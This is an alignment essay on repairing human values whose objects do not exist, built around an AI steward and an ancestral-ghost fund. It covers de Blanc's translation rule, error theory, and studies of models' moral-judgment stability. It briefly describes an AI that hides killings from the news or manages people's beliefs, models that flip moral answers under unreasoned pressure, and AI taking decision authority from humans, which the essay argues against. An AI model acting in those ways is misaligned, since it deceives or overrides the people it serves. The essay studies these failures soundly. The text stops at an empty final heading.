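# Who should repair a human value that refers to nothing: the AI, living people or idealized reflection

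## Values whose object does not exist, and the ways to repair them

Human values are about things, such as a child's health, the state of a forest, or the contentment of a dead grandfather's spirit. Sometimes the thing turns out not to exist, or the idea of it turns out to contradict itself. A person who wants to go on acting then has to replace the value with one that can guide action in the real world. This replacement is called *value repair*.

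People have made such repairs for as long as they have changed their minds about gods and spirits. The repairs are now also a technical problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on what people want. An AI may come to know the world better than the people it serves, and its model of the world may contain nothing that matches something they asked it to protect. Several replacements can then look equally reasonable, and someone has to choose which one the AI acts on. The AI could choose for itself, defer to living people, or follow a procedure that works out what people would want after ideal reflection.

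### World models and latent variables

A *world model* is the internal picture an agent uses to predict what will happen, including what will happen if it acts. Very little of that picture is raw observation, because eyes register only light and ears only vibration, and a person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from those signals. A *latent variable* is something in the model that the agent infers but never observes directly. Another person's happiness is one example, since an onlooker has to infer it from their expression and may mistake a grimace for a smile.

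Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued that human values are functions of latent variables in people's world models. An idealized person picks actions to maximize E[u(X)], the expected value of a utility function u over the variables X in that person's world model. Most of X is latent, meaning the person does not observe it directly. For example, the person cares whether strangers are in fact happy, including strangers they will never meet, and would not call it a success if an AI merely led them to believe so. So u concerns the real state of the world, yet its inputs are defined only in the person's model, which may be wrong about what the world contains.

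An AI that tries to help this person has two bad options. It can predict with the person's model and inherit the person's mistakes. A premodern thinker's model, for example, may be unable to represent genetic engineering, so it is useless for ranking plans that involve genetic engineering. Or the AI can predict with its own better model, which may contain nothing that matches the variables u takes as input. Showing the person pictures of possible worlds and learning from their rankings doesn't solve this problem. In Wentworth's example, people rank a world low when they see mass graves in its news broadcasts, and the AI may learn from this to keep the killings out of the news.

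The underlying question, which Wentworth calls the *pointers problem*, is which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. A concept's *referent* is the thing in the world that it picks out. The referent of "tree" is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about the next, so even an alien with very different concepts could find the pattern. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably have no referent.

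A better model can lack a match for ordinary concepts too. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as the example. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think the symptoms reinforce one another without any underlying condition. With five symptoms, a model without a hidden cause may need ten links, one for each pair, while a model with a hidden cause needs only five. The smaller number of links is a good reason to think in terms of a hidden cause, but only weak evidence that it exists. Suppose people ask an AI to get rid of depression, and the AI's model has all ten links but no variable for depression. Demski notes that the AI must not adopt the goal of convincing people that depression is gone.

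### Ontological crises

The mismatch can also arise inside a single agent, when its improved model no longer contains the terms of its goals. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* and gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to tell a good state from a bad one. De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which survive any change of model, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for those effects. The paper's own proposal, admittedly ad hoc, is to translate the goal by mapping states of the new model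 onto states of the old. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent that finds no match either fails or keeps searching its environment for something that fits.

Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, illustrated the crisis with a household robot that collects spare change. Its world model contains coins, furniture, people and pets, and its goals refer to those objects. A prankster then upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects with shapes and colors as input, so when it receives particles instead, it throws an error and the robot crashes.

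Dai added that people are in the same position. In the model they live by, the self, other people and "dumb matter" are basic kinds of thing, and pain is a sort of label on a person. Physics has no such kinds or labels. People get by because they keep the old model and the old values instead of upgrading, and consult physics for special purposes. Dai thought this clever but doubted that it would still work in a future where minds can copy themselves or merge. Dai also left open the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists.

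### Three ways for a value to lose its grip

Ontological crises differ in severity. The mildest is the discovery that a valued thing has unexpected parts. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. The article advises them not to despair that the universe contains only jiggling particles and no real heat. The warm water still contains heat, and if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default people should feel about Y as they felt about X. AI designers face the same kind of case when they specify a value. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, they must tell an AI what diamond is, which means telling it what a carbon atom is. They can define it as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, until someone asks what a proton is or whether quarks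 are made of unknown particles. The engineering may be very hard even though diamonds exist.

Values about ghosts are harder to repair, since nothing in the world plays the role ghosts were supposed to play. A person can hold both kinds of value at once. In the heat example, suppose some people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral doctrine on the goodness of caloric. After the discovery of kinetic energy, their fondness for warmth still refers to something real, but their doctrine does not.

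In the third case, the concept is incoherent. Some people value a will whose choices are neither determined by prior causes nor random. If that description contradicts itself, no possible world contains such a will, and an AI cannot work out what to look for. Arbital places free will roughly in this category, as a notion that matters enormously to moral responsibility but seems impossible to define coherently.

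The boundaries between these cases depend on what people are willing to give up. *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory* (Lutz, 2014) distinguishes a concept's negotiable commitments from its non-negotiable ones, using God as the example. A being who was all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good and the creator of the universe, but who never gave Moses the Ten Commandments, would still be God, whereas a being who was not perfectly good would not be. The belief that heat is a basic ingredient of the universe was negotiable, so the concept of heat survived without it. That a ghost outlives its body is surely non-negotiable. People disagree about which commitments of free will are negotiable. Many are content with a will that acts on its own reasons, even if it is caused to do so, while others reply that this is a different thing under the old name. So even deciding that a value needs repair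 can involve judging what its holders meant.

### The ancestors' ghosts

Wentworth's original example, a person who values the happiness of ghosts when there are no ghosts, is a weak illustration of the problem. Demski observes that this case looks fine, since nobody is there to be unhappy. Dai had made much the same point about losing faith in God, arguing that a world of people and matter is not very different from a world of gods, people and matter, because it is just the case where the number of gods is zero.

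Demski therefore makes the example harder by imagining a community in which nearly everyone tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. This idea is central to their moral thinking, and they explain why a person should be honest or diligent, or should not murder relatives, by what the ancestors would feel. Setting the number of ghosts to zero would still change little in their predictions about weather and harvests, but it would change much of their account of how to live.

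Demski sensibly replies that people who believe in ghosts can still think about a world without them. They are already disposed to respond in some way to learning that ghosts don't exist, so an AI that models them well enough can predict that response and serve the values they would have afterwards.

Demski strengthens the example once more. This time the person says that if they learned there were no ghosts, they wouldn't know what to do with themselves, and their beliefs would stop making sense. They would settle on something eventually, but they don't trust now that it would be good. For this person, a perfect prediction of their reaction is only a fact about their psychology, and they have refused in advance to let it decide what matters. As Demski puts it, "you need philosophical help to figure out how to update".

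Such people are probably not very common. Most people who stop believing in ghosts go on loving their children, because ghosts were how they explained the love and it never depended on them. This makes the example much less dramatic. But some practices did depend on ghosts, and the person in the last version asks for help telling these apart from what didn't.

### Four repairs, and a steward who must pick one

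Suppose the community has an AI steward whose world model contains no ghosts. Each year it receives a hundred coins with instructions to keep the ancestors content, and by custom it spends sixty on shrines and forty on care for old and sick relatives. What should it do with the money?

The steward could drop the value. In the narrow version of this repair, it removes only the ghosts' happiness from what people care about. The shrines get nothing, and the relatives keep their forty coins. This is close to the first of three reactions Demski lists to the news that ghosts don't exist, in which a person throws out the explanations but still thinks lying is bad. In the wide version, the steward also removes everything that people justified through the ghosts. Demski's second reaction is of this kind, and leaves physical pleasure, beauty and non-ceremonial dancing. Both versions fit the description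 "stop caring about ghosts", but the wide one also takes away the forty coins for family care.

Another repair attaches the value to the nearest substitute. Arbital describes the religious version, in which a believer who held that goodness is whatever God commands loses faith, looks for the closest thing to God, and bases the theory on that instead. An ancestor's ghost has several possible substitutes. If the nearest is the wishes the dead left behind, the steward carries those out, which may well include building shrines. If it is the memory of the dead among the living, the money goes to portraits and festivals. If it is the living elders, who will become ancestors themselves, nearly all the money goes to care. The steward can't use the old belief to decide which substitute is nearest, because the people who held it never needed a way to measure nearness.

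The steward could instead go back to the concerns behind the value. Arbital describes this as the more appealing course for the lapsed believer, who would retrace the steps to the feelings that came before the mistaken theory and fit those to the world as it is. Someone who instead looked for the nearest thing to caloric fluid might end up devoted to electricity, when what they had liked all along was being warm. In the community's case, the earlier concerns might be grief, gratitude, and the hope that one's own children will be as dutiful. Care for relatives would then keep its money and perhaps gain some, and a few shrines would stay open as places to mourn. This repair can also remove customs, such as widows staying unmarried for fear of a jealous husband's ghost. Demski's third reaction is similarly selective, separating what a person would have come to value anyway from the places where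 the ghost belief warped their values. But the earlier concerns are a reconstruction. Two honest historians of the same family could disagree about whether the shrines began in gratitude or in fear, and the budget would depend on which of them was believed.

Finally, the steward could act as if the ghosts existed and keep dividing the coins sixty to forty. This works well for routine spending, and nobody has to be told that the ghosts don't exist. It fails when a choice depends on a fact about ghosts. Suppose a flood ruins two shrines and there is money to rebuild only one. The steward's model can't determine which ancestors would mind more. If the steward instead judges the options by how convinced they leave the living that the ancestors are content, it is managing beliefs, the same mistake as in the depression example.

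### The same options for all of morality

Philosophers have considered similar options for morality as a whole. *Moral error theory* holds that moral judgments claim to describe objective moral facts, that no such facts exist, and that all moral judgments are therefore false. If the theory is true, people have to decide what to do with moral thought and talk. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, sort the options into abandoning it, retaining it, and reforming or replacing it. They note that few people feel a comparable urgency about phlogiston, a substance that scientists once thought burning things released, and suspect this is because so much of life depends on ethics. Jaquet (2020), in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, notes that atheists mostly give up their religious beliefs, but argues that people who learned that there are no arithmetical facts should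 still believe that 1 + 1 = 2, because the consequences of stopping would be terrible. Belief in the ancestors fits neither case neatly, because its content is religious but the community relies on it much as people rely on arithmetic.

Lutz gives the example of Errol, an error theorist whose friend Rachel is watching a news report about a serial killer and asks him whether it isn't awful. *Abolitionism* is the advice to give up moral belief and talk, which matches dropping the value in its wide form. Errol would then have to dodge the question or explain that nothing is awful. Lutz adds that he would also lose a psychological check on his conduct, and that this check serves his long-run interests. *Conservationism* is the advice to keep the moral beliefs. Jonas Olson, who defends it, recommends compartmentalizing, so that Errol would hold moral beliefs in daily life and accept error theory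 in the seminar room. Lutz replies that this amounts to believing and disbelieving the same thing, which is irrational and may be impossible.

Under *fictionalism*, people also keep using moral language, but without believing it. They treat morality as a story and play along, much as a Sherlock Holmes enthusiast tours London pointing out where Holmes saw Moriarty. Lutz objects that a moral fiction that actually stops people from stealing requires the kind of commitment that would send the enthusiast running to Baker Street to warn Holmes, and an enthusiast who did that would have lost touch with reality. Lutz prefers *substitutionism*, which removes from the moral concept the commitment that nothing satisfies and uses what is left (the "salvaged concept") in its place. Errol stops believing that murder is wrong, believes instead that he disapproves of murder, and keeps saying "murder is wrong".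 This is the nearest-substitute repair, and it involves some deception, since Rachel will take the words in their old sense. Lutz thinks the deception is minor because Rachel mostly wants to know that Errol shares her revulsion. It would be more serious for the steward, because if it moves the money to living elders and still calls it the ancestors' fund, people are giving money because of the name.

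Jaquet doubts that substitution is a separate option from abolition. Abolitionists object to moral judgments, and the substitutes are by design not moral judgments. Some abolitionists already recommend replacing morality with other aids to motivation. If one of them coined the word "rong" for what the substitutionist now means by "wrong", their policies would differ only in spelling. Jaquet thinks only one revision escapes this argument, a fictionalism in which people make-believe the original moral claims. The argument works less well against abolitionists, whom McPherson and Plunkett mention, who want to get rid of moral talk because of its bad effects, since they have a reason to reject a close copy. In either case, "we kept the value in a new form" and "we dropped it and found something else to do" can describe the same budget, so the steward should treat the label on a repair as poor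 evidence of what it preserves.

The comparison with morality has limits. Lutz ranks the options by how well they serve goals that nearly everyone has, such as holding true beliefs and getting along with friends. In *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism*, Williams considers what follows if all norms are in error, including the norm that one ought to take the means to one's ends. Williams therefore compares the options only by how effectively each promotes error theorists' desires, assuming these resemble other people's, and doesn't say what error theorists should do. That assumption is probably safe for most people. But the person in Demski's last version doubts the very desires they would be left with, so ranking the options by those desires assumes what they doubt. The steward would also be deciding what to do with somebody else's beliefs, whereas Errol is deciding about his own.

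### Proposing, choosing and reopening

More than one of the four repairs would leave the steward with consistent goals, so someone must choose among them on more than consistency. *Settling a repair* involves three powers that different parties could hold: proposing replacements, choosing one, and reopening the choice later.

The power to propose repairs can shape the outcome even when others choose. If the steward draws up a list of substitutes for the ghosts and leaves out the living elders, the community can vote freely on the list and still never consider the option it would have liked best. Choosing is the power people usually have in mind when they ask who decides, and it could belong to a council of elders, to every adult, to the steward, or to a forecast of what the community would say after long reflection. The power to reopen the choice is the easiest to lose without noticing. If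 the steward closes the shrines but keeps the land, the next generation can change its mind, but once the steward has sold the land and the last people who know the rites have died, the choice is permanent regardless of who made it.

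## Letting the AI decide

An AI could decide how to repair a value by applying a fixed rule or by studying the case and using its own judgment. Its designers would build in the rule, which would translate old goals into the terms of any new world model, and the AI would apply it without asking what anyone had cared about. The fixed rule is easier to assess because de Blanc wrote one down and tried it out.

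### A rule for translating goals

De Blanc's method works on simple world models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, a table Tˣ (a *transition matrix*) lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model uses T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one uses T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models have the same possible actions and sensor readings.

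The agent's goal is a utility function U, which gives every state of the old model a number. To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. A new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another, so φ is also a table of probabilities. It has one column for each new state, and each column adds up to one. The value of new state j is the average of the old values, weighted by its column:

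U₁(j) = Σᵢ U(i) φᵢⱼ

The method now depends on finding a good φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in names, φ should match the states up exactly, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should nearly do so. De Blanc therefore adds a map φ⁻¹ from old states back to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and a translated state should lead the agent to expect the same sensor readings as before.

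To measure "close", de Blanc uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions p and q are identical, and it grows when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. Summed over all the columns of the tables, the quantity to minimize is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has extra factors in the two sensor terms. That must be a misprint, since the tables would have the wrong sizes to multiply, and de Blanc's prose describes the terms as they stand here.)

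### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The obvious repair is to stand at the new right end. De Blanc allows, as a stretch, that the agent might stand one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

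A search program started from random values of φ and φ⁻¹ and improved them bit by bit. It got stuck at several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the matches below. The last column shows the result of applying the same φ to a different, imaginary agent whose goal was to stand in the third of the four cells.

| Cell in the new corridor | Matching cells in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
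|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) and 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gives the expected result for de Blanc's own agent. The imaginary agent's goal is more troublesome because, in a corridor of four, the third cell is both third from the left and next to the right end. In a corridor of five, these are different cells, and someone who wanted one may not want the other. Under the rule, the agent heads for the fourth cell and treats the third as about half as good. This result depends only on how the cells respond to actions and what the agent sees in them, not on why anybody wanted the third cell.

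The match is also less exact than it looks. An agent that steps right from the middle cell of the new corridor will certainly arrive in the fourth cell. Predicting this step through the old model means translating the middle cell into a roughly even mix of old cells two and three, moving both one step right, and translating back. This gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.36 and the fifth cell about 0.50. Even with the best translation the program found, this one prediction adds log(1/0.36), or about 1.02, to the total mismatch.

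### When nothing corresponds

De Blanc doesn't discuss what happens when a goal's object is missing from the new model altogether, but it follows from the mathematics. Each column of φ must add up to one, so every new state receives some mixture of old states, however badly they fit. The agent always ends up with a full set of values because the rule has no output that means "no match".

The ancestors' case is a small example of this. Suppose the steward's old model has just two states: the ancestors are content (value 1) or angry (value 0). After an offering they are content with probability 0.9, and without one with probability 0.3, whatever their mood was before. Their mood never affects what the steward sees. The new model has a single state, with no ancestors in it. The rule must still match this state to some mixture of "content" and "angry", and the mixture with the least mismatch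 is 60 percent content, halfway between 0.9 and 0.3. The world without ghosts therefore has a value of 0.6 whatever the steward does with the coins, so the ancestors no longer affect any decision. The steward has in effect dropped the value, although nobody chose this and 0.6 looks like an ordinary number.

Suppose the new model has two states, a tended shrine and a neglected one, which respond to offerings with the same probabilities and give the same sensor readings as the ancestors' moods did in the old model. The two models then differ only in names, so the steward gives "tended" the value it gave "content" and devotes itself to maintaining the shrine. If the care of old relatives had happened to follow the same pattern, the steward would have valued that instead.

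The leftover mismatch may not work as an alarm that makes the AI stop and ask. In the example with one ghostless state, the total mismatch is about 0.82. The single step from the middle of the corridor contributes more than that, yet nobody would say that the corridor agent's goal refers to nothing. Models of different sizes aren't strictly comparable in this way, but unfortunately better models usually do differ in size from the ones they replace.

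De Blanc notes that the method is too slow for large models. Someone may well invent a better one, but the question of who decides would remain. De Blanc imagines a programmer who writes a utility function for one model they understand. The rule then translates it into all the others before anyone switches the agent on. The programmer therefore settles every future repair by choosing a measure of mismatch, before seeing any case. A fixed rule has the advantages that outsiders can inspect it and nobody can change its results through flattery or persistence. However, two copies of the same agent could get stuck at different solutions, as de Blanc's program did, and end up with different goals.

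### The case for the AI's own judgment

Unlike any such formula, a more capable AI could read the community's songs and court records, work out what the shrines did for people in mourning, and notice that the masonry was never what mattered. The argument for letting it choose is roughly that some repairs are better than others no matter who chooses, that the AI is best placed to find the better ones, and that whoever is best placed to find them should decide. The conclusion needs all three claims, and they require quite different kinds of support.

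### Whether there is a better repair to find

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. If realism is correct, the question of what to do with the shrine money may have a right answer, and both the community and the steward could get it wrong. Some realists also hold that any sufficiently powerful mind that knew the moral facts would feel compelled to act on them. On this view, an AI of that kind would find the right repair and carry it out.

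Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, doubts this in the Arbital article on rescuing the utility function. People feel that some acts have a compelling rightness, but Yudkowsky thinks it is too much to expect the universe to contain a basic property that matches the feeling. People don't start out expecting one, since a hunter-gatherer who has never argued about the foundations of ethics has no commitment either way. On this view, "rightness" is one of the concepts that may need repair, so an AI can't simply use it as the standard for repairing the others. This doesn't refute moral realism, but realists still have to explain how an AI would detect moral facts, and knowing a great deal of physics and history may not be enough.

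Wentworth's reason for optimism doesn't depend on moral facts. Wentworth expects that a general method for matching concepts between world models probably exists and would fail on relatively few of them. When it did fail, it would report an error instead of returning a false match, which de Blanc's rule can't do. If that is right, most values, such as a value about trees, have one natural translation, and there is little for anybody to decide. However, Wentworth counts ghosts among the clear failures and sees no obviously correct way to handle such cases. Demski adds that people also have preferences about how to handle them. Good translation would therefore leave fewer repairs to argue over, but it wouldn't settle how to make the remaining ones.

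Yudkowsky's example of the confused agent is meant to show that the AI can't choose a repair just by looking for one that makes the person's values fit together. Among the people who valued warmth and then learned that heat is disordered motion, a confused person still feels the pull of warmth, can't connect it to moving particles, and wants the tension to end. They could erase every feeling about warmth, and afterwards they would not value warmth or wish that they did. Or they could come to feel about moving particles as they once felt about warmth. Either change would leave them fully consistent, with no wish to switch to the other, so the wish to be consistent gives them no reason to prefer one.

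Consistency is the part of the job that an AI can most easily check, but it doesn't determine which repair to make. A steward told to make the community's values coherent could close all the shrines or turn them into places of mourning, and truthfully report success either way.

Yudkowsky observes that arguments for caring about warmth have no effect on an agent that has already erased it, just as arguments for valuing paperclips have no effect on people. Only those who are confused can be persuaded, and the steward was never confused about the ancestors. Unless its builders gave it both the community's instructions and its attachment to the ancestors, it starts out like someone who has already dropped the value.

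According to Yudkowsky, an appeal to the confused person's existing intuitions breaks the tie, since it doesn't seem sensible to end up valuing nothing because the universe has parts. Yudkowsky also thinks it may be lucky that humans can't rewrite their own minds. Someone half persuaded by an argument to stop valuing warmth still has the old feelings and can recover, but an AI that edits its own goals may not be able to.

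Going back to the feelings behind a value doesn't always single out one repair either. Yudkowsky imagines a woman called Alice who believes in private property. Her parents taught her true facts about the economies of East and West Germany, and she has ordinary feelings about ownership and reward. Then it troubles her that property consists of atoms, and that her own body constantly exchanges them with the public air. She could give up on ownership, keep her theory and apply it to a changing collection of atoms, or set the theory aside and work out afresh what her feelings about reward require. Since her theory never rested on a false belief, she may well prefer to keep it. Yudkowsky lists several policies for deciding which theories should survive. One is to preserve them wherever that takes no enormous stretch, another is to distrust any theory that came from fragile reasoning, and another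 is to keep only the feelings. These policies are all consistent too, so an AI looking for a principled method of repair has to choose among them.

### Free will and the uses of a word

Philosophers who write about free will have faced this choice. Shaun Nichols assumes, for the sake of argument, that the ordinary notion of free will contains a mistake. Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, sets out the reasoning. In experiments, most participants say that people in a universe where prior causes determine everything have no free will. People also believe that their own choices are not determined. If that belief is false, should they conclude that free will doesn't exist, or that it exists and they misunderstood it?

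People used to think whales were fish, and when they learned otherwise, they kept the word and reclassified whales as mammals. But when they found that their beliefs about witches were false, they concluded that witches don't exist. Nichols traces the difference to two conventions about how words refer. Under a *descriptive* convention, a word refers to whatever fits the description people associate with it, and if nothing fits, it refers to nothing. Under a *causal-historical* convention, a word refers to the thing it was originally attached to, however wrong people are about that thing's nature. Nichols thinks speakers use both conventions, so "free will does not exist" can be true in one conversation and "free will isn't what we thought" in another.

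If the language allows both ways of speaking, the choice between them, and what to do about it, has to depend on practical interests. Nichols would keep blame and moral anger for moral and practical reasons, but thinks telling people that they lack free will is sometimes useful, for instance to restrain harsh punishment. An AI could know everything about the brain and the history of English and still not know which of these purposes to serve, or whose.

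Caruso accepts that reference is ambiguous but denies that this saves free will. If somebody once attached the words "free will" to something, Caruso argues, it was most likely the experience of acting freely. A long-distance truck driver can steer and brake on purpose the whole way without remembering the drive. Caruso thinks that if all action felt like that, nobody would have thought of free will. But the experience of acting freely presents choices as undetermined, and on Nichols's own assumptions they aren't. Caruso therefore concludes that free will doesn't exist under either convention. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, argues instead that the concerns that lead people to adopt one convention or the other give a strong reason to keep free will.

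The case for letting the AI decide is strongest if Caruso is right, because then there is something to discover and a very good philosopher could discover it. Careful thought can probably rule out many repairs, such as replacing devotion to caloric with devotion to electricity, or devotion to ancestors with devotion to masonry. It's much less clear that careful thought can always narrow the list to one.

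### How steady models' moral judgments are

If one repair is often better than the others, an AI that is good at finding it should at least not change its answer for irrelevant reasons. Researchers have tested language models for such changes by adding social pressure, giving the models more time to reason, and switching languages.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models respond to social pressure. They used 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, a collection of questions with answers assigned by people, and 1,000 factual questions for comparison. They posed every question as a choice between A and B. The models answered once without pressure and again with a remark that experts, or most people, favored a particular answer, with no reasons given. The remark supported the official answer in some cases and the other answer in the rest.

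After strongly worded remarks, models changed correct moral answers 37.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 36.8 percent of the time. They were more discriminating on factual questions, changing 31.8 percent of correct answers and 40.2 percent of wrong ones. Models with more factual knowledge changed fewer answers in response to misleading remarks about facts, but not about morals. When the researchers asked for brief reasoning before the answer, models changed 50.7 percent of their correct moral answers. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned and then changed its answer, and found that the reasoning included the remark in about four in five of the moral cases. An instruction to ignore outside opinion reduced the harmful changes to 16.3 percent, but it reduced the helpful ones almost as much.

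Kim and Flanigan treat the near-equality on moral questions as a distinct failing, which they call directional blindness, but it may not be one. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the official moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. If a model's first answer is unrelated to the official one, then "correct" and "wrong" are arbitrary labels on its answers, and there is no reason to expect one group to be more resistant to pressure than the other. This objection doesn't change the size of the effect. An endorsement without reasons overturned more than a third of the moral answers on average, although the figure for correct answers ranged from 10 percent in one large Llama model to 68 percent in GPT-4o-mini. The models are also old by now, and GPT-4o, which had the best factual knowledge of the nine, dates from 2024.

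*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios that included runaway trolleys, harmless taboos, pandemic triage and autonomous weapons. Each model judged every scenario three times with its reasoning mode off (or at its minimum) and three times with it on, and named the ethical theory behind its verdict. Reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek and 9 percent for Qwen. The named theory changed more often, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios.

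Those rates are low, and some of the changes are probably noise, since verdicts also varied between repeated runs of the same setting in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. But Claude's reasoning averaged only 33 tokens (roughly, word fragments), compared with 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's 1 percent is weak evidence about what long reflection would do. Many of the scenarios are also textbook cases that were almost certainly in the models' training data.

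The more relevant figures are for the 21 scenarios on which the five models initially disagreed. On average, 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Madur calls this increase suggestive because it isn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Reasoning also led a model to dissent in 4 of the 79 scenarios on which all five had agreed. Philosophers also disagree about most of the disputed scenarios, and a question about the ancestors' money would surely belong with them. One result in favor of reasoning is that it made three of the five models less likely to change a verdict when only details such as a person's race, age or occupation changed, and made none more likely to.

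Language made a larger difference. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Farid, Lin and colleagues gave moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish to 13 models with downloadable weights. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' verdicts in each language with those of its speakers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

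The scores count against the explanation that verdicts changed between languages because the models were following differences between communities, which wouldn't be a fault. Farid and colleagues examined the best model's reasoning more closely, and it also counts against that explanation. The model relied on utilitarian arguments, which judge acts by their consequences, in every language except Hindi, where it leaned toward duty. Its verdicts shifted with the language while its style of argument mostly stayed the same, and neither tracked local values well. This is a practical worry for a steward, because a community with ancestral shrines may not speak English.

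Farid and colleagues also used ETHICS, and their English scores on its parts ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. Models that score this well are not guessing, so the chance-level baseline in Kim and Flanigan's experiment is probably due partly to the A-or-B format.

### Whether they judge better than people

Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a stable judgment can still be a bad one. The argument depends on AI being better than people at choosing repairs, and none of these experiments could show that even if it were true. Madur compares models only with themselves and one another. The other two studies score models against human answers, so a model with better judgment than the people who wrote those answers would lose points for disagreeing with them.

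Supporters of handing decisions to AI can reasonably cite its extraordinary results in other fields, especially mathematics. But a mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a proof that neither could have found, and no one has a comparable way to check a repaired value.

Parts of the work can be checked. A historian can test the steward's account of how the shrines began, and next year's figures will show whether the old people were better looked after. An AI may already be the best adviser the community could have on such questions. The evidence gives much less reason to trust it with the remaining question of what gratitude to the dead should become once there is nobody to receive it.

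### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Even if better evidence showed that the steward chooses repairs more wisely than anyone in the community, it wouldn't follow that the steward should decide. A surgeon who knows which operation has the best odds still needs the patient's consent, partly because the surgeon may not know what else the patient cares about. A better-informed surgeon would overcome that problem, but the patient would still have a say because it is the patient's body. Similarly, the ancestors' fund involves the community's own money and its own dead, and a way of mourning that people worked out for themselves may be worth more to them than a better one from outside.

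People do give experts authority. A building inspector can close a bridge without asking the drivers. The inspector has this power because a public body granted it for a purpose settled in advance, and that body can take it away. A retired engineer can't close a bridge, even if she knows more about bridges than the inspector. The community could likewise vote to let the steward choose, but the steward's standing would come from the vote. Emergencies are the main exception, since someone who knows how to restart a heart shouldn't wait for permission, but the shrine budget isn't urgent.

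In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about a much larger version of this step. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Supporters of that view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that by the same reasoning it would be irrational or even unethical to keep control of other things AI does better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also defended human agency.

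Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the report the same day, and Axios stood by it. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. As Mills noted, Amodei had previously said that people would in many cases want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, though he had also favored giving "life-critical" decisions to AI.

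Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman instead called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would keep the gap in expertise from growing so wide that the AI would be the obvious one to decide.

All of these people sell AI, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of commercial posturing, so their statements are better evidence of what each will defend in public than of who is right. Still, none of the executives in these reports defended the general claim that better judgment alone confers authority. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, who also works at OpenAI, thinks the industry expects AI to take over steering society mainly because this seems inevitable. Even if that forecast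 is correct, it doesn't give an AI the right to decide anything.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task counts against letting the AI settle repairs. Passengers choose where a self-driving car will take them, and everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Repairing a value is more like changing the destination because the town they chose doesn't exist. Dividing forty coins among sick relatives is a task, but deciding what the other sixty are for, now that the ancestors are gone, is much closer to governing, even in one village.

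### An AI that only asks

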